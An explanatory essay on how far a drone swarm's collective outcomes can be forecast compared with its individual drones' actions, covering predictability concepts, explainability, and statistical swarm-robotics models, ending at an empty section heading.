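# Predicting a drone swarm as a whole and predicting its individual drones

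## What is a drone swarm, and what is there to predict about it?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small aircraft, that coordinate with one another toward a shared goal. Armed forces want swarms for jobs such as reconnaissance, acting as decoys and overwhelming air defences. An operator gives the group a task, and software on the drones divides up the work, so no person decides which drone goes where. A commander can therefore know a lot about what a swarm will accomplish but very little about what any one drone will do. Conversely, an engineer can know every rule in every drone and still fail to predict what the group will do.

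In October 2016, three US Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. The US Department of Defense, which announced the test the following January, reported that the swarm had no leader and could adapt as drones joined or dropped out. An engineer on the test said in NAVAIR's *'60 Minutes' showcases work at China Lake* that it was more than three times larger than any swarm launch he knew of. CBS's 60 Minutes, which filmed the test, reported in *Military Drones* that people on the ground gave the drones three square miles to patrol and left them to work out how.

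William Roper, who ran the Pentagon office behind the test, had trouble getting permission to fly because the range staff he approached wanted a flight plan for each drone, and he had none. He recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* that he could instead "draw a box and make sure they don't leave that box". *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that fighter crews already search for targets inside an assigned box. Those crews, however, can explain where they mean to go next.

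A flight plan is an individual-level prediction, a forecast of what a particular drone will do, where and when. Roper's team could not offer that, but they had better hopes of a collective-level prediction, a forecast of some quantity that describes the whole swarm, such as how much of the three square miles the drones would patrol. Roper showed the CBS crew a smaller group of eight drones with orders to fly down a road. The drones exchanged radio messages many times a second while they divided up the task, and he conceded that it looked "helter-skelter". He wanted them to settle on a good enough solution and act on it. Someone watching the screen would have found it much easier to guess that the drones would fly down the road than to guess which drone would end up over which stretch of it.

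### Swarms, agents and autonomous weapons

There is no generally accepted definition of "swarm". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's working definition is multi-robot systems in which the robots coordinate their actions to work collectively toward a goal. Some of the experts they cite would accept a swarm of two robots, while others would require at least forty. An agent is one member of the swarm. Here it is usually one drone, although *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) allows for swarms that include a crewed aircraft or fixed sensors.

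A swarm is different from an autonomous weapon, which on Verbruggen's reading is a weapon system that can select and engage targets without human intervention. The Perdix drones at China Lake formed a swarm but carried no weapons, while a single missile that picks its own target is an autonomous weapon without being a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a case in between, in which an operator chooses a target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack it. The drones then determine which of them will strike according to distance and payload, so the operator cannot say which drone will hit the target.

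Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions among agents and that no one programmed into any individual agent. A flock of starlings turns together although, as far as biologists can tell, each bird responds only to the birds nearby. Emergent behaviour need not be surprising, and engineers often tune their machines to produce it. It can also be a fault. *Stronger together*, a press article on military swarms, describes attack drones that fly in a queue, each watching the one ahead, so that if the first misses its target the second takes over. A drone that loses sight of its predecessor may jump the queue and drag its followers along, because each follows the one ahead. Presumably nobody programmed a drone to lead the others out of turn.

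Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for deriving the group's behaviour from the rules of the individual robots. The designers know what each unit can do because they built it, but predicting the behaviour of the group can still be extremely hard.

### Four ways to coordinate

How much anyone can foresee depends partly on how the drones divide the work. Verbruggen sorts swarms into four arrangements:

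- One leader. A single drone receives the order "search the valley" and assigns a strip of ground to every other drone.
- Layered leaders. Several squad leaders each receive a part of the valley, and each divides that part among the drones in its squad.
- Consensus, by voting or auction. The agents exchange messages until they agree. In US Air Force trials in 2021, which Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes, four bombs dropped together communicated to settle which would hit which target.
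- Reaction to neighbours. Each drone adjusts to the drones around it, as fish do in a school, and no agent holds a plan for the group.

Perdix seems closest to consensus, judging by Roper's account of drones that allocate a task by radio, though the public descriptions do not explain the algorithm. Real designs may well combine arrangements. For example, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli imagine a swarm that shares data by consensus and follows a leader for its route. They also judge that simpler control arrangements are, with one exception, easier to predict.

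Verbruggen notes that many swarm roboticists would not call anything with a central planner a "swarm". A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, uses a similarly strict definition, in which a true swarm adapts in real time with no central controller or designated leader drone and does not need an internet connection. The broader usage is more practical for discussing prediction, since a commander whose swarm has one leader still has to predict what the followers will do.

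### Many drones at once

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, distinguishes drone swarms from "drones en masse", in which many drones are used together but do not communicate autonomously. People coordinate all their actions, either live or through a program written in advance. Verbruggen suggests calling attacks of this kind "proto-swarms".

Even specialists can disagree about whether a group of drones is a swarm. Kallenborn uses the drone display at the 2018 Winter Olympics to illustrate what swarms can do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say it was not a true swarm, because an external computer commanded each of its 1,218 drones and the drones made no decisions. They seem to be right by Kallenborn's own definition. The display had more than ten times as many aircraft as Perdix, yet anyone with the choreography could have said where each one was supposed to be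 at any second.

Much of what people call swarming in Ukraine has been the use of many drones at once, without the drones coordinating among themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that both sides coordinated groups of drones through several human operators, who used battle-management software and ordinary communications (CNAS 2024). In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) argue that cheap drones have ended America's near monopoly on precision strike. Drones don't need to coordinate with each other to have this effect, as long as there are enough of them.

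An enemy can break up a swarm by jamming the radio links between its drones, as Kallenborn observes. Drones launched en masse have no such links, although their link to the operator remains a weak point. A forecast for a swarm therefore depends on an assumption about the links between drones that a forecast for a mass launch doesn't need.

### What is in service

In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that no military swarm was operational. A few months earlier, Verbruggen had written that operational swarms were a few decades away. Both statements are now out of date. According to *Stronger together*, the Israeli military used the first combat drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, to track down groups firing rockets. It is unclear how those drones communicated, so it is hard to say how much of a swarm they were.

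In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation and now its defence minister, announced that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms and that the first should enter service by the end of that year. *Stronger together* reports that several Ukrainian suppliers are already deploying swarming systems on a small scale, including Sine Engineering of Lviv, whose system is called Pasika.

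That is still a small addition to ordinary drone warfare. Bolen (2025), writing in a Marine Corps University journal, describes uncrewed combat vehicles as scattered through armed forces in small numbers and used for reconnaissance and isolated strikes. Civilian use is further behind. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, knew of no commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm, and they list uncertainty about how swarms will behave among the reasons regulators and operators hesitate to adopt them. Anyone who wants to forecast a swarm in 2026 therefore has plenty of simulations and laboratory trials to learn from, but very little public experience from the field.

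### What a complete prediction contains

A complete prediction about a drone swarm specifies the quantity being predicted, the time span, the precision and the conditions. If any of these is missing, the forecaster can always explain away a failure. For example, it is hard to say what would count against "The swarm will find the target", because it includes no time span, precision or conditions.

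Roper's box is a forecast of each drone's position for the whole flight, provided that navigation works, but only to within an area of three square miles. A flight plan predicts the same thing over the same period far more precisely. So the argument with the range was partly about how precise a forecast of one drone has to be before anyone will let it fly.

The conditions under which a prediction holds are easy to forget. Kegeleirs and Birattari describe a "deployment gap", in which control software that works on one kind of robot does worse on another. For example, random-search settings that suit the Kilobot, a tiny laboratory robot, perform poorly on the e-puck, another small one. Verbruggen adds that the few outdoor demonstrations of swarms assumed good communications and used either simplified surroundings or a smaller swarm. A success rate from such a trial may not hold under other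 conditions.

Suppose forty identical drones have to search a square of five kilometres by five for a stranded truck (all the figures here are invented). Each drone flies at 15 metres per second and photographs a strip 50 metres wide, so it covers 750 square metres a second. Together they cover 30,000 square metres a second. The square is 25 million square metres, so searching all of it takes at least 14 minutes, regardless of which drone searches which part. The drones could only reach that minimum if their strips never overlapped and they lost no time turning, so a sensible planner allows 25 minutes.

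Here are six forecasts for that mission, three about drone 17 and three about the group. All six assume light wind, working satellite navigation, no jamming and a stationary truck.

| About | Quantity | Time span | Precision | Further conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone 17 | Distance from a certain crossroads | At minute 10 | Under 50 metres | Messages between drones arrive as they did in simulation |
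| Drone 17 | Whether it stays inside the square | Minutes 0 to 25 | Yes or no | Its boundary software works |
| Drone 17 | Whether it is the first to photograph the truck | Minutes 0 to 25 | 1 chance in 40 | Some drone finds the truck; the drones share the ground evenly |
| The group | Share of the square photographed | By minute 25 | 85 to 95 per cent | At least 38 drones keep flying |
| The group | Whether any drone photographs the truck | By minute 25 | 9 chances in 10 | The truck is equally likely to be anywhere; no camera misses it |
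| The group | Number of drones lost | By minute 25 | Two or fewer | No fault strikes many drones together |

The crossroads forecast is the same kind of prediction as the flight plan, and the planner should not expect to get it right. Where drone 17 is at minute 10 depends on a long series of small events, such as a late message or a neighbour that turned wide in a gust. An engineer with a perfect record of these events could perhaps replay the flight in a simulator and find drone 17 in the right place, but no such record exists before launch.

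Forecasts about single drones are not always harder than forecasts about the group. The forecast that drone 17 will stay inside the square is about as safe as any in the table, provided the boundary software works. The 1 in 40 forecast is also sound, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision. Among the group forecasts, the share of ground photographed is the easiest to predict, because it doesn't matter which drone photographs which strip. The chance of finding the truck follows from that share. If the truck is equally likely to be anywhere in the square and the cameras never miss, the chance that a drone has photographed it by minute 25 equals the share of the square that the planner expects the drones to have covered by then.

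The planner can say almost nothing useful about the minute at which the swarm will find the truck, though this is also a property of the whole group, because the truck may lie under the first strip or the last. The forecast of two or fewer losses is reasonable if drones fail one at a time, but the forty drones are identical and run the same software, so a single bug could bring down most of them.

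Which of these forecasts a person needs depends on the job. The rescue coordinator can plan with the share of ground photographed, without a forecast for any individual drone. Even an accurate forecast of that share won't help a helicopter pilot who has to cross the square at minute 10. She needs to know the position of every drone near her route, or an altitude that no drone will exceed.

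## How do technical predictability, operational predictability and understandability differ?

Someone who calls a drone swarm "unpredictable" may mean that it could do worse in the field than in trials, or that nobody knows where the drones will fly or what damage they will do. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, but UNIDIR (2020), in its press release *Mystery Machines*, still found "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable. The study it announced, Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), tried to clear this up. It splits predictability into three kinds and treats understandability as a separate property.

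### Three kinds of predictability

Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs a task as well in use as it did in testing, earlier use or training. Suppose the forty drones searching for a stranded truck carry software that recognised 97 out of 100 trucks in photographs during trials (all figures about this search are invented). If it also recognises about 97 in 100 on the real search, its technical predictability is high. Software that recognised 50 in 100 in both places would have the same technical predictability, though it would be much less useful.

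Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate an autonomous system's individual actions on a given mission. Drone 17 has low operational predictability because the planner can't say where it will be at minute 10.

Predictability of effects is the degree to which people can anticipate the outcomes of using a given system for a given task in a given environment. It depends on the other two kinds, though not in a fixed proportion. If the planner expects the drones to photograph 90 per cent of the square, and the software recognises 97 per cent of the trucks it sees, the chance of finding the truck is 0.90 × 0.97, or about 87 per cent. If it has snowed and the software recognises only 60 per cent of snow-covered trucks, the chance drops to 54 per cent. The forecast of the effect is then wrong because the technical forecast of 97 per cent recognition was wrong, even if every drone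 flies exactly where the planner expected.

How much the operational part matters depends on which effect the planner cares about. Suppose the drones carry small warheads and have orders to destroy the truck. Whether they destroy it may hardly depend on which drone attacks or from which side, but whether they also damage a house beside the road may depend on both. A planner who correctly predicts both the performance and the actions can still be wrong about the effect. For example, a drone may hit the expected building at the expected minute and set off ammunition that nobody knew was inside.

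Holland Michel considers some operational unpredictability unavoidable in autonomous systems. People use autonomy for situations they can't script. A planner who leaves drones some freedom to respond to what they meet can't know their responses without knowing what that will be. Better engineering doesn't remove this problem, because a drone working perfectly will still turn aside for a crane that is missing from the map. The US research organisation CNA (2017) had already complained that the Pentagon underappreciated the "fundamental unpredictability of autonomous systems".

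### What raises or lowers each kind

Technical predictability depends mostly on how closely the conditions of use match the conditions of testing. UNIDIR (2021) explained, when announcing Holland Michel's follow-up report on data problems, *Known Unknowns*, that an autonomous system needs data from its surroundings that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used. Such data are hard to get in war, where smoke hides things and enemies disguise them. Testing in more varied conditions helps, but it has limits. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes in the input to a neural network can produce chaotic changes in its output, so success with one photograph doesn't guarantee success with a nearly identical one.

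A system that keeps learning in the field is even harder to predict. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, points out that learning can make a system more accurate at certain tasks but also less predictable. Earlier test results apply to an older version of the software, and retesting can't keep up if the software never stops changing.

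Operational predictability falls as the mission gets longer, the area gets larger and more cluttered, and the system gets more freedom. A drone that picks one of three headings every minute has 9 possible routes after two minutes and 59,049 after ten. Commanders can reduce this number by restricting the system. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists limits on location, environment, payload and functions among the constraints operators may impose. Each restriction also reduces the adaptability that made the drones worth using.

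A system's effects are easier to predict when its surroundings are well known and the system can't do much. An unarmed drone weighing a few hundred grams can do only limited damage, however strangely it flies. A commander might reasonably accept very low operational predictability in that drone but not in one with a large warhead.

### A reliable system can fail unpredictably

Reliability is how seldom a system fails. Two hypothetical drone models show how it differs from predictability. The first fails on one flight in ten, always because its battery gives out below −10 °C. The second fails on one flight in 10,000, but in a different way each time. For example, one drone climbs until its battery is empty, and another lands on a motorway. The first model fails a thousand times as often, but its operator can check the temperature and keep the drone grounded when it is too cold. The second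 model's operator has no such check and can only try to limit the damage from a failure she can't describe in advance.

Testing can show that the second model is reliable without showing how it will fail. If its makers fly it 3,000 times without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 flights, provided that real flights resemble the test flights, but they will have no failures to study.

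Holland Michel said in UNIDIR's announcement of *Known Unknowns* that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous ones are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This creates what Spazian and colleagues call a paradox about blame. It may not be possible to hold anyone responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated. Yet everyone knew that the system would fail somehow, and this might itself be a reason to have expected harm.

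"Unforeseeable" seems too strong, though, if it covers every failure of every autonomous system. Self-driving cars sometimes brake hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist and are hit from behind. Cummings (2026) analysed crashes in California in 2023 and found that possible false detections of this kind were by far the largest category. In 50 per cent of the crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the self-driving car, compared with around 30 per cent for human drivers. These are shares of crashes, so they don't measure how often self-driving cars crash. An engineer can now foresee that a fleet will have this problem and estimate how often, but the driver behind a self-driving car still can't foresee that it will brake for nothing in the next two seconds.

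Reliability figures also apply only within the range of behaviour they cover. A speaker in the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argued that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours. This is plausible, but a commander who relies on such a figure has to know when the weapon has left that range.

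### Understandability, explainability and transparency

*The Black Box, Unlocked* states in its abstract that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. The second demand is for understandability, the degree to which a particular person can grasp why the system does what it does.

Suppose that at minute 10 drone 17 leaves its strip and flies across the square. Drone 23 had a low battery, so the drones held an auction for its strip, and drone 17 won. The programmer who wrote the auction can work this out from the log in a minute. An operator who is watching forty icons and talking on the radio sees only that a drone has left its strip. If her screen displays "17 replacing 23, low battery" and she has time to read it, she will probably understand too. The drone's software is the same in every case, but the person, her workload and the interface differ, so a developer can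 make the swarm more understandable by improving the screen without changing the drones.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) defines opacity as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine". One form, taken from Jenna Burrell, is technical illiteracy, in which the machine is opaque because the user lacks the training to understand it. Training would therefore make the same machine less opaque to that user. Spazian and colleagues conclude more generally that predictability and understandability are not static or universally measurable, because both depend on the person's capacity to understand the system and on the surroundings. A manufacturer who advertises a swarm as "understandable" has not specified who can understand it, and researchers who want to measure understandability have to run experiments with actual operators.

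Explainability differs from understandability, though the two are easy to confuse. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) reports that in the technical literature, explainability means having a clear and sufficient account of how a system works and reaches its decisions, without every calculation. Some researchers separate this from interpretability, which concerns whether the people operating a model can follow how it functions and why it made a certain decision. Wood (2024) describes explainable AI as research into how to explain artificial systems and make them understandable to the people concerned. Explanations are therefore a means to understanding, and they can fail to produce it. The log contains a good explanation of drone 17's flight, for example, but it won't help an operator who has no time to open it.

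An explanation can also be wrong. Marijan describes a common technique that trains a simple surrogate model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the outputs of a neural network that nobody can read. Suppose the tree agrees with the truck-recognition network on 95 photographs out of 100. On the other five, it explains a decision that the network didn't make. Even where the two agree, the tree may have reached the same answer in a different way. An operator with a bad explanation may be worse off than one who knows that she doesn't understand the network. Marijan cites critics who call what this technique produces "ersatz understanding", and *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) warns that models with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as models without them.

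The term "transparency" is used even more loosely. Marijan reports that some governments take it to mean disclosing information about how their military AI works and how they test it, while others take it to mean that their own commanders understand a system well enough to step in when it goes wrong. She calls openness towards a military's own operators "internal transparency" and openness towards other states "external transparency". If a country published all the code of its search drones, the drones would be transparent to outsiders, but the operator would know no more about drone 17 than before. A secret swarm with a good screen and a well-trained crew would be transparent to its operators but not to other states.

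### Predictable but opaque, readable but unpredictable

The truck-recognition software is predictable and opaque. Let it be a neural network with millions of parameters, so that nobody can say why it calls one grey rectangle a truck and another a shed. In trials it got 970 photographs out of 1,000 right. If the next 1,000 photographs come from the same kind of terrain, weather and camera, a statistician can forecast that it will get between about 955 and 985 of them right, and such forecasts will hold roughly 95 times in 100. The statistician doesn't need to know anything about the inside of the network. (She can't say which photographs it will get wrong, but the planner doesn't need that to estimate the chance of finding the truck.)

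*AI, Trust, and Teaming* is more critical of opaque systems, arguing that black boxes tend to entrench "a degree of necessary unpredictability" because nobody can be completely confident how they will behave in a particular deployment. This is true, but nobody can have complete confidence in a transparent system either. A more convincing argument is that understanding helps when conditions change. Suppose an engineer discovers that a network recognises trucks largely by their shadows. She can then predict trouble on overcast days without testing, whereas someone who has only test records from sunny days has no reason to expect it.

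Rules that are easy to understand don't guarantee predictable behaviour. Suppose a drone flies among tall masts and follows one rule: fly straight, and on coming within a metre of a mast, bounce off as a billiard ball bounces off a round post. The drone travels 20 metres between bounces, and the forecast starts with its heading wrong by a hundredth of a degree. The drone will then meet the one-metre circle around the first mast at a slightly different point from the one forecast, where the edge of the circle faces a slightly different way. A nearly head-on bounce multiplies the heading error by about 1 + 2 × 20/1, or 41. The error is 0.4 degrees after one bounce and about 17 degrees after two, which over the next 20 metres puts the drone some six metres off course, so it misses the mast it was forecast to hit. The forecast is useless from then on, and a real gust would disturb the heading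 by much more than a hundredth of a degree.

There is nothing random about the drone's rule. The same thing happens in the Lorenz model, a very simplified picture of moving air that *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* uses to illustrate forecasts that depend on the starting point. In its usual form, it consists of three equations for three changing quantities:

- dX/dt = 10(Y − X)
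- dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y
- dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

An error in the starting values grows roughly tenfold every two and a half units of the model's time, so two forecasters whose starting values differ by one part in a million will disagree completely after 15 or 20 units. But when they plot a long run, both get the same picture, a curve that loops around one of two lobes and then the other. They can forecast the shape of the curve indefinitely, though not which lobe the model will be on at a given moment.

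The billiard-ball drone is still easy to understand, because anyone with a recording of the flight can explain each turn. This has some value even when it doesn't help with forecasting. Spazian and colleagues note that people who assess an autonomous system after its use need to understand why it behaved as it did. For an accident investigator, an understandable drone that flies erratically may be better than an opaque one with an excellent record.

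### One drone and the whole swarm

Each of these properties can belong to a single drone or to the whole group. For the truck search, they come out as follows.

| Property | Drone 17 | The swarm of forty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical predictability | Will its software recognise trucks as often as in trials? Yes, in similar weather. | Will the drones cover as much ground as in trials? Yes, if the trials used forty drones in similar conditions. |
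| Operational predictability | Which strips will it fly, and when? Very hard to say. | Which drone will fly which strip, and when? Harder still. |
| Predictability of effects | Will it find the truck? The planner can give only a small chance. | Will any drone find the truck? Probably, with a chance of about 87 per cent. |
| Reliability | How seldom does it break down in flight? | How seldom does the group cover less than 85 per cent of the square? |
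| Understandability | Can the operator tell why it left its strip? Yes, if her screen gives the reason. | Can she tell why the south is finished and the north isn't? The cause may lie in hundreds of messages between drones. |

In Holland Michel's scheme, "operational" refers to the system's individual actions, though a soldier might well take it to mean whether the operation will succeed. The actions of a swarm are largely the actions of its drones, so a swarm whose drones choose their own routes will score low on operational predictability. It can still score high on predictability of effects, as in the table, when the outcome doesn't depend on which drone does what.

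*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) makes a similar point about intelligent systems in general. People can usually predict the outcome of a common physical process without knowing what particular atoms will do, and can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps. The paper is otherwise pessimistic, and concludes that unpredictability will always make 100 per cent safe AI impossible.

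Unpredictable behaviour by individual drones may make a swarm more reliable in reaching its overall objective, because the enemy finds the swarm harder to defend against. *Responsible AI Symposium*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, makes this argument about the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone made by the Emirati company Halcon. The commentary reasons from what the manufacturer advertises and gives no trial results. It also anticipates the objection that a swarm with unpredictable drones no longer has the explainability or transparency that people require. Unpredictable drones aren't necessarily unexplainable, though, since an operator who couldn't have predicted that a particular drone would cross a square may still understand why it did.

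The argument for unpredictable drones also treats the enemy's uncertainty and the operator's as the same thing, though only the enemy's protects the swarm. If a computer generates zigzag routes in advance from a secret number, the operator can calculate every turn and the enemy can't. Once the drones start responding to what they find along the way, the operator loses most of this advantage. Her uncertainty is then a drawback of letting the drones adapt, and doesn't itself make them harder to shoot down.

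A single drone can also be easier to predict than the swarm. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions between drones can create feedback loops and other emergent effects, so a good technical forecast for drone 17 doesn't carry over to the swarm.

### The "predictability problem" and other definitions

Mariarosaria Taddeo and her co-authors (2022) use a broader term, the "predictability problem", for the limited certainty with which anyone can predict how an AI system will behave once deployed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies the term to large language models that advise military decision-makers, and stresses that the problem remains even when these systems are functioning as designed. The term therefore covers a model that recommends a sensible plan nobody had thought of, as well as one that invents an enemy battalion.

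The broad term suits a discussion of all military AI, including software that only gives advice. It is less helpful to someone deciding what to do about a particular system, because it combines problems with different remedies. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* allows that unpredictability may be inherent in language models, but also holds, citing Taddeo and her co-authors, that thorough evaluation can reduce the predictability problem. These claims are easier to reconcile with Holland Michel's distinctions. Evaluation can show how well a system performs and under which conditions it gets worse, which improves technical forecasts. It reveals much less about what the system will encounter on a given day, and therefore about what it will do.

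Other sources define these terms differently. Marijan treats transparency as a broad term that covers explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) lists unpredictable behaviour as one challenge and "Lack of Explainability (Transparency)" as another, so it equates explainability with transparency and treats predictability as separate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* also gives unpredictability and lack of explainability separate headings, but it attributes the unpredictability partly to neural networks behaving as black boxes. A government that promised "transparent" drones could therefore meet one of these definitions but not another.

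The differences matter most when a rule depends on the word "unpredictable". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. If "unpredictable" meant that nobody could anticipate each individual action, the ban would cover almost any swarm that chooses its own routes, whereas a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects might allow many of them. The ICRC conference session in 2024 included the question "what does 'predictability' require?" and the claim that focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. The claim is right about a weapon that reliably destroys every vehicle on a road, including ambulances, because that weapon is predictable in all three of Holland Michel's senses. But a commander must be able to foresee that outcome to make an informed choice about whether to launch the weapon.

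## How can a group be predictable when its members are not?

Suppose a hundred drones reach a fork between a northern and a southern valley, and each drone's software tosses a coin to pick one. Nobody can predict which way drone 17 will go. But a planner who forecasts that between 40 and 60 drones will fly north will be right about 96 times in 100. She needs to know only that the coins are fair and that the tosses don't affect one another.

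Averaging of this kind is the best-known way for unpredictable individuals to form a predictable group, but there are others. Spare drones can make up for missing ones, and drones can correct an imbalance in the group when they notice it. Engineers also make identical drones choose at random so that they don't all go to the same place.

### Averaging over many independent choices

Let each of N drones act with probability p, where "act" could mean flying north, finding a target or breaking down. Score 1 for a drone that acts and 0 for one that doesn't. A single drone's score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), the variance being the average squared distance from the mean. If the drones choose independently, their variances add up, so the number of drones that act has variance Np(1 − p). The standard deviation is the square root of that. Dividing by N gives the spread of the fraction of drones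 that act:

standard deviation of the fraction = √(p(1 − p)/N)

In a large group, the result falls within two standard deviations of the mean about 95 times in 100. For the fair coin, p is 0.5:

| Drones | Expected to fly north | Standard deviation of the number | Standard deviation of the fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 16 | 0.016 |

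As the swarm grows, the fraction of drones in the northern valley gets easier to predict, but the number gets harder. A planner who must provide a landing pad for every drone there needs about 3 spare pads for a swarm of ten and about 32 for a swarm of a thousand. The spread of the fraction also shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many drones.

The drones don't have to be alike. If 50 drones each fly north with probability 0.9 and another 50 each do so with probability 0.1, the planner should still expect 50 in the north. The standard deviation is 3 drones instead of 5, because each drone's direction is easier to predict.

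A bigger swarm won't correct a wrong probability, however. Suppose a software fault raises the real chance of flying north to 0.6. With ten drones, the planner forecasts two to eight in the north and is still right about 95 times in 100. With a thousand, she forecasts 468 to 532, but about 600 fly north, and she is wrong nearly every time. The formula also fails if the drones' choices are linked, for example if each copies the drone ahead.

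Few real drones choose their paths at random, but other factors make them similarly hard to predict. In *A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems*, Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan (2004) mention friction, battery power, stray light and sound, and noise in sensors and motors. Each robot also meets others whose paths are just as complicated, so nobody can know in advance which robots will meet. Lerman and colleagues nevertheless consider the behaviour of the whole swarm "statistically predictable", by which they mean its average over many runs. They warn that a model of this average doesn't reproduce any single experiment. A single run usually comes closer to the average in a larger system, because the fluctuations are usually smaller relative to the total.

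### A hundred drones search a thousand cells

In an invented example, a planner sends 100 drones over a search area divided into 1,000 cells, and each drone has a 3 per cent chance of seeing any given cell. One drone misses a given cell with probability 0.97, so all 100 miss it with probability 0.97^100, or about 0.048. The planner should expect the drones to see about 952 cells, or 95 per cent. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.952 × 0.048), which is 6.7 cells or about 0.7 percentage points, so she can forecast that the drones will see between roughly 94 and 97 per cent of the cells.

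For drone 17, she can predict only that it will probably see between 20 and 40 cells. If she listed the 30 cells she thought it would see, she should expect to get about one right.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Every drone has the same chance with every cell. Cells under thick trees would lower the total.
- The drones search independently. None follows another, and none avoids ground that another has covered.
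- Whether a drone sees one cell has no bearing on whether it sees the next. This is unrealistic, because a drone that sees a cell usually sees its neighbours too. The 95 per cent doesn't depend on this assumption, but the 0.7 points do. If the cells formed a closed loop and each drone saw an unbroken stretch of thirty starting at a random place, the standard deviation would be 2.3 points.
- All hundred drones complete the flight and deliver their pictures.
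- A cell stays searched once a drone has seen it, so nothing moves into it later.
- The 3 per cent is correct. At 2 per cent, the drones would see 87 per cent of the cells, and at 4 per cent they would see 98.

This way of searching is wasteful. The drones make about 3,000 sightings to cover 952 cells, whereas 34 drones could cover the whole area if their searches never overlapped. But the hundred drones don't need a plan, a leader or a radio link to each other.

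### Testing the idea on real robots

All this arithmetic treats a drone's behaviour as a series of chance events. In *Collaboration through the exploitation of local interactions in autonomous collective robotics*, Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues (2001) checked whether that works for real machines. They put two to six miniature wheeled robots called Kheperas into a round arena 80 centimetres across, with four sticks standing in holes. Each stick is too long for one robot to pull out, so the first robot to find it lifts it halfway and waits. If a second robot grips it from the opposite side before the first gives up, the stick comes out, and the experimenter then puts it back. In the runs with real robots, the Kheperas sent each other no messages and met only by chance.

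The model ignores where each robot drives. A robot detects a stick from 6.4 centimetres away, so each stick has a detection circle that covers 2.6 per cent of the arena. In each 1.15-second time step, a searching robot therefore has a 2.6 per cent chance of finding any given free stick. The chance is 0.9 per cent if another robot is already holding the stick, because the searching robot has to arrive from the right side. Ijspeert and colleagues measured all the distances, speeds and delays beforehand with two real robots and adjusted none of them to fit the results.

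They then made 20 runs with the real robots, each about 20 minutes long, with waiting times of 5, 30, 100 or 500 seconds. Almost every observed rate of successful pulls was within one standard deviation of the model's average, and all were within two. This is a good result for a model with no parameters to tune, but the test was lenient. Groups this small vary a lot from run to run, so a forecast can be fairly inaccurate and still pass. There was also only one real run for each combination of group size and waiting time.

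The model also reproduced the effect of changing how long the robots were programmed to wait. When there are more robots than sticks, waiting a long time helps because some robot is always free to assist. When there are fewer, robots that wait a long time end up holding a stick each, with none free to help. An engineer could therefore use the model to choose a waiting time for the group without knowing which robot would find which stick.

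This model still rolls dice for each robot separately. Martinoli, Easton and Agassounon (2004), in *Modeling Swarm Robotic Systems*, also built one that tracks only the average number of robots in each activity. In its simplest version, where robots either search or hold a stick, the rate of successful pulls is

C = p × S × H

where S is the number of robots searching, H is the number holding a stick, and p is the chance that a given searcher finds a given held stick from the right side in one time step. If S and H add up to a fixed total, C is highest when they are equal. For example, twenty robots form 100 possible pairs when ten search and ten hold, but only 75 when five search and fifteen hold. No individual robot appears anywhere in the equation.

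For groups of two to six robots, the fuller version of this group-level model didn't match the simulations, while the robot-by-robot model did. With 8, 16 or 24 robots in a larger arena, both models agreed well with the simulations. Oddly, the two models disagreed again at 200 to 600 robots. One source of error is that the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. Suppose six robots spend half their time with two searching and four holding, and the other half with four searching and two holding. The number searching times the number holding is always 8, but multiplying the averages gives 3 × 3, or 9.

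Martinoli and colleagues had no more than six real robots, so they could check their predictions for larger groups only against simulations. Even the detailed simulator slightly overestimated the performance of the real robots, whose grippers sometimes dropped a stick early or got tangled. The experiments provide decent evidence that random draws can stand in for individual robots, but much less evidence that equations for the group alone can predict the behavior of a large swarm of real ones.

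### Any drone can do the job

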